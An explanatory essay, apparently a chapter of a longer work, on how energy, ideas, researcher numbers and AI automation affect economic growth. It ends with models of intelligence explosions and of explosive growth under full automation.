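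Modern sources supplied less than 5 percent of Sweden's energy in 1850 and about 80 percent in 1950. The technology for using them improved by about 7 percent a year at first, slowing to about 3 percent by 1890. Yet Kander and Stern find that this innovation initially added only 0.03 percentage points a year to growth, because the economy used so little modern energy. Until 1890, slower improvements in the use of traditional energy contributed more. Growth accounting counts an invention's contribution only in the year it appears, so it misses the later benefit from wider use. A technology can therefore improve quickly for decades before it visibly affects the growth of the whole economy.

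### From muscle to thought

*Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) explains why labour would become the limiting factor once engines had made power plentiful by separating two kinds of work that people do. All production needs physical action and instructions for that action. "Hardware" covers the sources of physical action, including human muscle as well as machines, and "software" covers the sources of instructions, including human thought as well as computer programs.

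Output is Y = F(X, S), where X is hardware and S is software. Machines can replace muscle and programs can replace thought, but hardware and software are complements. A crane can replace many people carrying stones, but a person or a program must still decide where the stones go.

In a preindustrial economy, hardware consists mainly of muscle and land, so output per worker has a ceiling however good people's ideas become. Engines remove that ceiling because investors can keep adding machines. But before computers, all instructions had to come from human brains, so mechanisation made thought scarce relative to physical power. Growiec and colleagues argue that this shortage raised wages and the rewards for education from the late nineteenth century onwards. In their model, the effective labour that sustains Solow's balanced growth path is mostly human thought combined with better knowledge.

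The model doesn't explain why the steam engine appeared when it did. It also assumes that fuel and materials never run short, so it deals with the supply of machines more than the supply of energy.

Growiec and colleagues measure the four inputs in the United States between 1968 and 2019 using records of working hours and investment and a database of what people do in about 1,000 occupations. Output grew by 2.7 percent a year.

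| Input | Growth per year | Share of output growth |
|---|---|---|
| Physical labour | 0.8% | 6% |
| Physical capital | 2.8% | 24% |
| Human thought | 2.8% | 42% |
| Digital software | 4.8% | 28% |

These shares depend heavily on assumptions. Growiec and colleagues assume that technology makes thought and programs 1.5 percent more productive every year, and this assumption accounts for about half of the measured growth in human thought. They also choose the model's parameters partly to match average output growth, so the four inputs should be expected to explain nearly all of it. When they use German data to allow for jobs becoming less manual over time, the share of digital software rises to 47 percent, while the share of human thought stays at 42 percent.

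The figures don't test whether thought became scarce during the Industrial Revolution. Since 1968, software as a whole has grown by 3.5 percent a year and hardware by only 1.8 percent, so hardware has become scarcer relative to software. With the σ of 0.83 that Growiec and colleagues use, this would raise hardware's share of income from about 42 to 46 percent. Within software, though, human thought grew more slowly than computer programs, and they set σ between those two at only 0.36. In their model, human thought therefore still limits the supply of software, even though software as a whole has become less scarce.

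### Useful work as the driver of growth

Ayres and Warr make a much stronger claim for energy. They write that physical work is "still by far the dominant driver of growth", and that economists mistake much of its effect for technical progress.

Their measure starts from exergy, the maximum work that an energy source could do. Engines and furnaces waste part of it, so Ayres and Warr multiply exergy by the efficiency of conversion to get what they call useful work. If a power station burns the same amount of coal but wastes less of it, useful work rises although energy use does not. In the United States, the fuel needed to generate a unit of electricity fell by a factor of nine during the twentieth century.

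They use this production function:

Y = A × U × exp[aL/U − b(U + L)/K]

U is useful work, and A, a and b are constants. Doubling all three inputs doubles output, as in the Solow model, but here A does not grow, so any growth in output has to come from the inputs.

Ayres and Warr fit the function to US data from 1900 to 1998. The function fits poorly with raw exergy instead of useful work, because output grew faster than capital, labour or exergy. With useful work, it follows output closely until the mid-1970s. About 12 percent of growth after that remains unexplained, and they suspect information technology is responsible. In *Useful work and information as drivers of economic growth* (2012), Warr and Ayres again find a good fit up to 1973–74 and a small but growing gap afterwards.

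A close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because series that all rise together can fit many different explanations. In a study of the years 1929 to 1969 cited by Ayres and Warr, capital and energy alone explained over 99 percent of the variation in US output, and the model attributed nearly all of it to energy. When electricity replaced energy in the model, the fit was almost as good, but nearly everything was attributed to capital. Useful work also includes the efficiency of engines and furnaces, so using it as an input moves some technology out of the unexplained remainder and into that input. This is informative about what kind of technology mattered, but it does not show that energy could have driven growth without innovation.

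Growth could also cause energy use, since richer people drive more and heat larger homes. Researchers often test the direction of causation by checking whether past energy use improves forecasts of output. *Causality Between Energy and Output in the Long-Run* (Stern and Enflo, 2013) describes the large literature on the question as "fairly inconclusive" and notes that most studies use data covering short periods. *The Role of Energy in Economic Growth* (Stern, 2010) reports that energy use does help to predict output when the tests include capital and other inputs. Causation may well run in both directions. Cheap power lowers the price of goods and raises demand for them, which raises wages and gives firms a reason to replace more workers with machines.

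### Why a small cost share can be misleading

Payments for fuel and electricity are only a few percent of US output, according to Ayres and Warr. In a competitive economy, 1 percent more energy would therefore raise output by only a few hundredths of a percent, which is hard to reconcile with energy being the main driver of growth.

Ayres and Warr object that national accounts record no payments to nature, and that energy passes through many stages of production, each of which multiplies its effect. The accounts leave out services such as clean air, but they record what firms pay for coal and oil. The argument about stages is weak. The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that, in an efficient economy, the effect of a small improvement in an industry depends on that industry's sales relative to total output, however many stages production has.

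Stern and Kander's better reply is that energy's cost share is small because energy is abundant. Losing most of it would still be very costly. Suppose energy accounts for 10 percent of costs, close to the Swedish figure for 2000, and other inputs stay the same.

| Energy lost | Fall in output if σ = 0.65 | Fall in output if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 8% | 7% |
| 90% | 33% | 21% |
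| 99% | 75% | 37% |

But this reply does not support the claim that growth today depends mainly on energy. If energy is abundant, adding more of it does little for output, and growth depends mainly on something else.

### Output growing faster than energy use

World energy use grew by a factor of 3.5 to 4 between 1820 and 1913, according to Malanima. World output grew at about the same pace, by a factor of a little under 4 in Roodman's series.

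Energy use and output have since grown at different rates. The United States used about as much primary energy in 2024 as in 2000, although its output had grown by almost two-thirds. Part of the change in rich countries could come from importing energy-intensive goods, but the world as a whole cannot do this. The International Energy Agency estimated that world energy demand rose by 2.2 percent in 2024 while output rose by 3.2 percent, so the energy needed per unit of output fell by about 1 percent. Energy use per unit of output also differs widely between countries at similar levels of development. Malanima reports that people in the United States and Canada used about 200,000 kilocalories each per day in 2016, compared with just over 100,000 in western Europe, but their output per person was far less than twice as high.

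Stern attributes most of the fall in energy use per unit of output to better technology and higher-quality energy, especially electricity. Shifts towards less energy-intensive industries played a smaller part, as did replacing energy with other inputs. Replacing energy with machines saves less energy than it appears to, because making the machines also takes energy. One study of the US forest products industry between 1958 and 1984 found that this extra energy use offset much of the fuel saving, and in some years all of it.

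These trends are strong evidence against a fixed link between growth and raw energy, but weaker evidence against a link with effective energy. In Stern and Kander's simulation, effective energy grew more than twice as fast as the quantity of energy after 1950. But they infer energy technology from the same model they use to explain growth, so this is not an independent test. Ayres and Warr instead estimate useful work from engineering data, and they find that it grew faster than US output until about 1970 and more slowly afterwards.

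Energy was probably a major limit on growth in the nineteenth century, but there is little sign that it has been the main one in rich countries since 1950. It could become the main limit if demand grew faster than supply. A lasting rise in energy's cost share would be a better warning sign than a rise in energy use, which could mean that energy had become cheaper.

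## Researchers as the limiting factor on new ideas

Solow's model takes as given the technical progress that has driven most growth in rich countries since about 1950. Later models explain the pace of that progress by the number of people looking for new ideas, so the number of researchers could limit growth.

### Why ideas differ from other inputs

Economists call ideas "non-rival" because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Every factory in the world can copy a loom design, for example, but only one factory at a time can run a particular loom. Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this property in 1990.

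An economy that doubles its factories and workers can double its output with the designs it already has. If the designs also become twice as productive, output quadruples. Each idea is worth more in a larger population. An improvement that saves every weaver one hour a week saves 100 hours a week in a town with 100 weavers and a million hours a week in a country with a million, but someone only has to think of it once. A larger population also contains more people who might think of it. So population growth can speed up progress for everyone, even though it leaves less land for each person.

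### Kremer's loop

Kremer's 1993 paper combines non-rival ideas with the Malthusian model. If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, twice as many people have twice as many ideas. Better technology eventually leads to a larger population, which has still more ideas.

In the simplest version of this loop, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. If a world of 10 million people grew by 0.02 percent a year, a world of 100 million would grow by 0.2 percent and a world of a billion by 2 percent. Garfinkel thinks the ancient data are too poor to support this hyperbolic pattern.

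Kremer also had evidence that does not depend on ancient growth rates. As Davidson recounts, Kremer compared five regions that had long been isolated. Their ranking by technology in 1500 CE exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The probability of an exact match by chance is 1 in 120. But five regions are a small sample, and something other than population may explain the match. Eurasia, for example, seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia.

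The fall in birth rates in the late nineteenth century broke the loop, because extra output then made people richer instead of more numerous.

### The idea equation

Economists often describe the production of ideas with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = cR^λA^φ

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is its yearly improvement, R is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually between 0 and 1, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if the easiest discoveries have already been made.

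Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, cR^λ/A^(1−φ). This stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the research workforce grows at a rate n and technology at a rate g, then λn must equal (1−φ)g. Long-run growth is therefore

g = λn/(1−φ)

With λ = 0.75, φ = −0.5 and a research workforce that grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4/1.5, or 2 percent a year. If the workforce grew by only 1 percent, technology would eventually grow by 0.5 percent. If the workforce stopped growing, technology would keep improving, but its growth rate would fall to 1 percent after 33 years and 0.5 percent after a century. By then, technology would be at 2.5 times its starting level, compared with about seven times if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

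Doubling the number of researchers once, while their number keeps growing at 4 percent a year, raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. Technology at first grows by 3.4 percent a year, then growth gradually returns to 2 percent, leaving technology 41 percent more advanced than it would have been. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a Solow-type model with a research sector, where saving and research intensity mainly affect the level of output, while population growth drives its long-run growth.

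Models of this kind are called semi-endogenous because they explain how technology improves but still take population growth as given. Romer's theory instead sets φ at exactly 1, so that a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth and more researchers produce permanently faster growth. With a constant number of researchers, growth would explode if φ were slightly above 1 and fade if it were slightly below. Davidson cites a proof by Jakub Growiec that a wide class of growth models needs a similarly exact condition to produce steady exponential growth.

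Philippon's additive growth corresponds to φ = 0 with a constant number of researchers. But the research workforce has grown, so if TFP has risen in a straight line, φ must be below zero.

### More researchers for the same growth

Evidence that φ is below 1 comes from comparing research effort with its results. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. Across a range of industries, products and firms, they find that research effort has risen substantially while research productivity has fallen sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

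Ideas can get much harder to find even in a field with very high returns to research, as they did in the chip industry. If chip density doubled every two years, it doubled about 20 times over the roughly four decades compared, while the research workforce doubled only about four times. Each doubling of the workforce therefore went with about five doublings of density.

If the idea equation is right, steady growth of 2 percent was possible only because the research workforce kept growing. Part of that increase came from population growth, and the rest came from a rising share of people working in research. Neither can continue indefinitely at the old pace. The United Nations expects population growth to slow considerably this century, and the share of people in research can't exceed 100 percent. Davidson thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that population growth ultimately explains recent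 exponential growth, and so expects growth to slow unless AI prevents it.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, accept that US research spending has roughly tripled since 1977 while growth in sales per worker has stayed fairly flat, but they dispute that this shows ideas are getting harder to find. They object that Bloom and colleagues infer the number of new ideas from economic growth, which also depends on regulation, competition and much else.

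Fort and colleagues count patents instead, using census records of all US private firms with employees. Patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017 but fell among publicly traded companies, which helps explain why earlier studies reported a decline. Patents also became more responsive to spending. A 1 percent increase in a firm's research spending was associated with 0.26 percent more patents at the start of the period and 0.48 percent more at the end. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship did not weaken. The part of growth that patents do not account for declined.

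Patents are an imperfect measure of new ideas because many ideas are never patented, and firms may have become more willing to patent minor ones. Fort and colleagues respond that if patents had lost value, the link between patents and growth should have weakened. They also suggest that firms may be gaining less from other firms' ideas than they used to. This would be hard to detect from each firm's own patents, but it could still mean that useful ideas are getting scarcer across the economy.

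Either way, the same growth now takes more research. The dispute matters for AI because automated researchers would help less if something other than a shortage of ideas is slowing growth.

### When AI researchers make progress accelerate

AI systems that can do research could increase the research workforce without population growth. One way is to pay for more of them out of output. In a simple version, AI systems do all the research and receive a fixed share of output, but a constant number of people still do all the other work. Once investors have added enough machines, output is proportional to A, so R is too. Replacing R with A in the idea equation makes technology's growth rate proportional to

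A^(λ+φ−1)

Growth accelerates if λ + φ is above 1. For φ below 1, this is equivalent to r = λ/(1−φ) being above 1. In the earlier example r is 0.5, so growth slows even though every improvement in technology supports more researchers.

AI researchers could also increase their own numbers by improving AI software. If A now stands for the efficiency of that software, doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. R is again proportional to A, and growth again accelerates if r is above 1. But r is now the value for AI software, which could be much higher than the value for technology in general. Researchers call the resulting acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

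*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months. The table shows how long later doublings would take if AI took over all AI research at that point, with λ at 0.6 and computing power constant.

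| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 months | 4 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 1.5 | 9 months | 5 months | 2.6 months |

With r at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into about six years, so something else would have to limit progress before then. The speed of the acceleration also depends on λ and the starting pace.

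### Davidson's argument of 2021

Davidson considers AI systems that do ordinary work as well as research. Output can then pay for more AI workers, which produce more output even without new ideas. New ideas also raise output, which pays for more AI systems, which find more ideas, so AI systems replace the people in Kremer's loop. Davidson finds that for realistic values of λ and φ, this feedback is strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

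One objection is that growth may have stopped accelerating because ideas became harder to find, not because families had fewer children. If so, a larger AI workforce might not restart the acceleration. Davidson replies that in several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating in the twentieth century if population had continued to respond to output.

The idea equation shows why that is plausible. In a Malthusian economy, feeding 1 percent more people takes only α percent more productivity, where α is the exponent on land. Kremer's loop therefore accelerates if r is above α, a much easier condition to meet than r above 1. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate an α of 0.54 for preindustrial England. With r at 0.5, the loop would not accelerate at that α, but it would if α were 0.1, as it might be in a modern economy that depends little on land. Any acceleration in farming societies therefore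 needed higher returns to research than this or a smaller role for land.

Davidson put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by 2100 at more than 30 percent, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third, which gives a combined chance above 10 percent. The economists in a survey that Davidson cites were far more sceptical. All of them thought growth in output per person was at least 90 percent likely to average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. But the organisers showed them growth figures only for the twentieth century and did not mention advanced AI.

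### Estimates of the return to AI research

Since 2021, AI systems have taken over a good deal of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, a single leading AI company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers on the computing power it already has.

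The best-known estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill's 2025 paper, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They compare past improvements in AI software with the growth of research inputs, and get central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years, so that a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

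These estimates attribute all past progress to researchers, although the computing power available for experiments was also growing. When Ho and Whitfill count this computing power as a research input, r falls about threefold, to below 1. They also warn that the idea equation is being applied far outside the conditions in which anyone has observed it.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* from the research organisation Forethought adjusts r downwards for shortages of computing power and upwards because AI researchers would become more capable as well as more numerous. The adjusted r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Forethought estimates a roughly 60 percent chance that software progress would at first accelerate after full automation.

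Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration while people still do part of the work. They measure capabilities with an index from the research group Epoch AI. They calculate that each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for this to happen. The actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising. That figure is a rough estimate based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them. The shortfall doesn't contradict an r above 1, which applies only once AI does all the research.

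### Experiments, computing power and human judgement

AI researchers might generate ideas faster than computers can test them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses data from four AI companies to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power. Their estimate depends on how they measure experiments. In one version, labour and computing power are good substitutes, so a software intelligence explosion looks possible. In the other, which assumes that useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, they are such poor substitutes that an explosion looks impossible.

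Chan and colleagues think there isn't yet enough evidence to choose between these versions. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales and may get better at it. Researchers could settle much of this by testing how well discoveries made with little computing power carry over to models near the frontier.

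Software progress could also speed up greatly before a shortage of computing power for experiments limited it. In one example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and computing power is 0.83, which limits the speed-up to about 30-fold even with an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers. The earlier formula for the ceiling set by a fixed input gives 32-fold if computing power initially accounts for half of costs.

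Tasks that only people can do would limit research in a similar way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a large set of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. As AI takes over some of them, human researchers concentrate on the rest. The table shows the most research the same people could do with unlimited AI labour, calculated from Tadepalli's formula with σ = 0.61.

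| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum research, compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 times |
| 90% | 370 times |
| 99% | 130,000 times |

The last few human tasks therefore matter a great deal, but a long acceleration doesn't require full automation. Progress can keep accelerating if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough and also becomes efficient enough to supply the extra labour. Both are needed, because without efficiency gains the same computing power has to cover more work, and without further automation the tasks left to people limit how fast research can go.

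From recent trends, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 (plausible range 0.60 to 8.22) for the growth in what AI can do and 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) for the growth in its efficiency. Both estimates are very uncertain. Both returns must be above 1 for progress to become explosive, and it does so in 49 percent of simulations. The simulations leave out the computing power needed for experiments, so they can't show whether a shortage of it would stop the acceleration.

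Judging which experiments are worth running may be one of the last tasks left to humans, though Chan and colleagues report that AI systems already sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

Some work also takes a fixed amount of time. Training a leading model can take three months or more, although companies can improve an existing model in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the related problem that a large research team can't do all of its work in parallel. In the idea equation, this would lower λ. Past data may understate the problem, since no research field has gone from thousands of researchers to millions in a few years.

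### Feedback across fields

Besides improving AI software directly, better AI can contribute indirectly by helping engineers design chips and by earning money that pays for more computers. Cunningham and colleagues give a general rule for adding up such effects. For each path from better technology to new discoveries, they take the percentage response of each step to a 1% increase in the step before and multiply these responses together. Progress accelerates if the total across all paths is above 1.

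For example, a 1 percent improvement in AI software might speed up further improvement by 0.4 percent directly, because old ideas help with new ones, and by 0.5 percent through a larger AI workforce. The total is 0.9 percent, which is less than the original 1 percent, so progress slows. But if revenue from the better software paid for 0.3 percent more computing power, the workforce would grow by another 0.3 percent and add 0.15 to the total. That would bring it to 1.05 percent, and progress would accelerate.

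*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a whole economy in which research in each field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate do not change this result if automation advances fast enough.

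The six-year figure is a property of the model more than a forecast, but it does show that an r below 1 for software would not rule out an explosion. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* likewise rates the slower loops as more likely to sustain acceleration by themselves, with estimated chances of about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The high past returns in chip design fit this ranking. But designing and building chip factories takes years, so the loops most likely to keep accelerating are also the slowest to start.

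### Faster AI progress and faster GDP growth

AI could improve explosively without causing explosive growth in output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI software more efficient, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. AI research is unusually easy to speed up because it is mostly digital and researchers can quickly measure whether a change worked. In biology, by contrast, slow and costly experiments may hold AI systems back. If AI could affect only tasks that account for 10 percent of the economy's costs, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between those tasks and everything else was 0.5, even unlimited AI progress would raise output by only 11 percent.

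The gain would be much larger if AI researchers could work in every field. With the earlier values of λ = 0.75 and φ = −0.5, suddenly multiplying the world's research workforce by 100 would make technology improve about 32 times faster at first. But unless the workforce also grew faster afterwards, technology growth would stay above 30 percent a year for only about a year and a half, and would eventually return to 2 percent. Technology would end up ten times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. Even during this burst, actual growth would probably be slower, because the idea equation allows no time for experiments, new supply chains or regulatory approval.

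AI might also change which ideas researchers pursue. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) cite a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 percent. In their own model, AI makes radical inventions easier, but it also helps competitors replace them sooner. Beyond a certain level of automation, firms may therefore turn to smaller, less risky improvements. Some evidence points the other way. After AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, became available, biologists did more research on proteins whose structure had been unknown.

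## Growth when machines can replace all human labour

If machines could do everything workers do, reinvestment alone could keep output growing, as in the weaving economy without weavers. The growth rate would depend on how much the machines produce and how much of that output people reinvest.

### How diminishing returns disappear

The balanced economy in the earlier Solow example has 250 units of capital, an output of 100 and an α of 1/3. The table shows what happens if investors keep doubling its capital while technology and population stay fixed.

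| Capital | Output if people do the work | Output per unit of capital | Output if machines do the work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 100 | 0.40 | 100 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 126 | 0.25 | 200 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 159 | 0.16 | 400 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.10 | 800 | 0.40 |

Each doubling of capital raises output by only 26 percent when people do the work, because the same workers are spread over twice as many machines. If machines do the work instead, each doubling of capital also doubles the supply of labour.

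To derive this result, Trammell and Korinek divide capital into ordinary equipment, with a share z, and robots, with a share 1−z. If a unit of robots does the work of θ people, the total workforce is L + θ(1−z)K. After enough investment, robots outnumber people so heavily that L hardly matters, and Solow's production function becomes

Y = (zK)^α × [Aθ(1−z)K]^(1−α)

K now appears twice, and its exponents, α and 1−α, add up to 1. Collecting everything else into a single number B gives

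Y = BK, where B = z^α × [Aθ(1−z)]^(1−α)

B is output per unit of capital, assumed to be 0.4 in the table. It stays constant as long as technology and the mix of robots and equipment don't change.

Economists usually write this as Y = AK and call it the AK model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* traces the forecasts of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu to this model, which in its simplest form sets capital's exponent to 1. Here, though, the exponent of 1 follows from the assumption that machines can replace workers. A critic would have to argue that machines can't do all the work, or that production also needs an input that investment can't increase.

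Robots might be able to do every job before investors build many of them. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, a robot costs a fixed amount of output while better technology keeps raising wages, so robots eventually become cheaper than people. Full automation therefore happens even if robots never improve, much as factories eventually become profitable in Hansen and Prescott's model.

### Saving and the growth rate

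Capital still changes by sY − δK each year, where s is the share of output that people save and δ is the share of capital that wears out. Replacing Y with BK and dividing by K gives

growth = sB − δ

If B is 0.4 and δ is 0.05, saving 20 percent of output gives growth of 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. Saving 50 percent gives 15 percent growth, and even saving everything would give 35 percent, only slightly above the threshold for explosive growth. Full automation alone therefore need not cause explosive growth. At a 20 percent saving rate, this economy grows no faster than it did with human workers and improving technology.

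Doubling the saving rate from 20 to 40 percent permanently raises growth here from 3 to 11 percent, whereas it left long-run growth unchanged in the Solow example. Trammell and Korinek note that automation could raise or lower saving. It shifts income from wage earners to owners of capital, who currently save more, but some of those owners are retirees who want to spend their wealth.

Growth accelerates if B also rises. A 2 percent annual rise in B adds 2 percentage points to output growth directly and makes each year's investment more productive.

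| Year | B | Output growth, saving 20% | Output growth, saving 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 5% | 17% |
| 35 | 0.8 | 13% | 37% |
| 70 | 1.6 | 29% | 77% |

This is a Type I growth explosion, and AI researchers could make B rise faster still.

Most technical progress has raised output per worker rather than output per machine, so history gives little reason to assume that B will rise by itself. Trammell and Korinek expect this to change after full automation, because firms gain more from technology that makes capital more productive once labour no longer limits output.

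### Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of 2023

A forecast therefore needs an estimate of B. Erdil and Besiroglu include an early one in their review, based on the cost of computing. They start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and calculate that hardware to match it would cost about $15,000 per worker. They put AI workers into a production function with an exponent of 0.7 on labour, and set its other values from a US workforce of 165 million and a capital stock of $70 trillion. In this model, if people save about 20 percent of output, it grows by more than 30 percent a year with no improvement in technology.

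If we ignore depreciation, as they largely do, this implies a B of about 1.5, almost four times the value in the example above. B is high because AI workers are cheap and the production function lets firms use very many of them. Their figures imply about $6,400 of other capital per AI worker, compared with about $424,000 per US worker today. That is plausible only if 66 workers can share the equipment that one uses now and still add a lot to output. The formula sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital at 1. If σ is closer to 0.5, a shortage of equipment would hold growth well below their estimate.

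The result also depends on the cost of computing. If matching a brain took ten times as much computing power, people would have to save all their output to reach 30 percent growth. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would make up a tenfold difference in less than a decade. Their cost figures leave out robot bodies.

This calculation is one of three arguments for explosive growth in the review. The others are that AI could speed up research, and that even partial automation could cause a large one-off rise in output. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider nine objections. One is regulation, since governments could restrict large training runs or require people to supervise AI in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because countries would compete for the economic and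 military benefits. They compare it to nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also cite Britain's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out, and the government had given up by the 1840s.

They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against placing much confidence in that figure. The smuggling of blueprints is weak evidence about AI, because large data centres are harder to hide. Better software could, however, make smaller data centres sufficient.

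### Whether any task stays beyond machines

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the path to full automation. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can. In their model, tasks are ranked by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and machines take over harder tasks as computing improves. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5.

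The outcome depends on whether the ranking of tasks by difficulty has an upper limit. If there are always harder tasks, people always have some work that machines can't do. But the human brain has finite computing power, so there may be a hardest task that people can perform, and machines could eventually perform it too.

| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Long-run output growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
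| Business as usual | Fall by 1% a year, never run out | 2% | Keep rising |
| Full automation in 20 years | None after year 20 | 18% | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Full automation in 5 years | None after year 5 | 18% | Collapse after about 3 years |

Korinek and Suh set B at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, and households in their model choose to save 56 percent of output, so growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 18 percent. This is nine times the business-as-usual rate but well short of explosive, mainly because households consume the other 44 percent of output.

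Wages can collapse before machines can do every task. With the simulation's starting capital, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82 percent of tasks, because the whole workforce would crowd into the rest. If automation then slowed, investors would keep adding machines until labour became scarce again. In a fourth scenario, with a burst of rapid automation followed by slow progress, wages start to recover after about nine years.

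The speed of automation matters as well as its end point. Korinek and Suh's formulas imply that an economy in which people always kept some tasks could still grow as fast as a fully automated one. Its output growth would approach 18 percent if machines took over at least 9 percent of the remaining tasks every year.

Some human tasks may also be unimportant for growth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, which might include hospitality and the arts. Output can keep growing without more supplementary work. Once AI does all the bottleneck work, output becomes proportional to computing power, apart from a fixed contribution from people, and eventually grows at the same rate as computing power. Restrepo takes that rate as given. The recent growth of computing power is a poor guide to it, because computing power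 can outgrow the economy only while it makes up a small part of it. According to Trammell and Korinek, the computing power of all Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, but US spending on information-processing equipment is still less than 2 percent of GDP.

### A calculation from 398 industries

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, used data on individual industries to work out how fast an automated economy could grow. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) calculates the self-reproduction rate, the fastest rate at which the economy's stock of machines and buildings could grow if people reinvested all output.

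In a hypothetical economy with two industries, making $100 of machines a year takes $50 of steel and a stock of $100 of machines. Making the steel takes another $100 of machines, so the economy uses $200 of machines to make $100 of new ones each year. If a tenth of the stock wears out each year, $20 of the new machines replace worn-out ones and the other $80 add to the stock, so the economy grows by 40 percent a year.

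Binder applies the same reasoning to 398 US industries. Official tables for 2017 record what each industry buys from every other industry per dollar of its output. Binder combines them with data on how much capital each industry uses, what that capital consists of and how quickly it wears out. The total is about $34 trillion, including roads, water systems and public power stations. The last step is to find the mix of industries that can all grow at the same rate, with each making exactly what the others need, and for which that rate is as high as possible. (In mathematical terms, this is an eigenvalue problem.)

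Labour still costs something in this economy, because firms have to build robots and data centres. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and works almost all the time, doing the work of about four people. Humanoid robots now cost a few hundred thousand dollars, but manufacturers make them in small numbers, and Tesla is aiming for less than $20,000. Binder uses the same estimate of the brain's computing power as Erdil and Besiroglu. On that estimate, a $425,000 share of a data centre replaces about 130 workers, since people work only about 2,000 hours a year. In total, replacing a manual worker takes roughly $11,000 of capital.

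The table gives the number of years the economy would take to double if people reinvested everything.

| Use of existing plants | Free labour | Assumed robot and computing costs | Ten times those costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Full capacity during existing shifts | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| Day and night, with normal maintenance | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of the week | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

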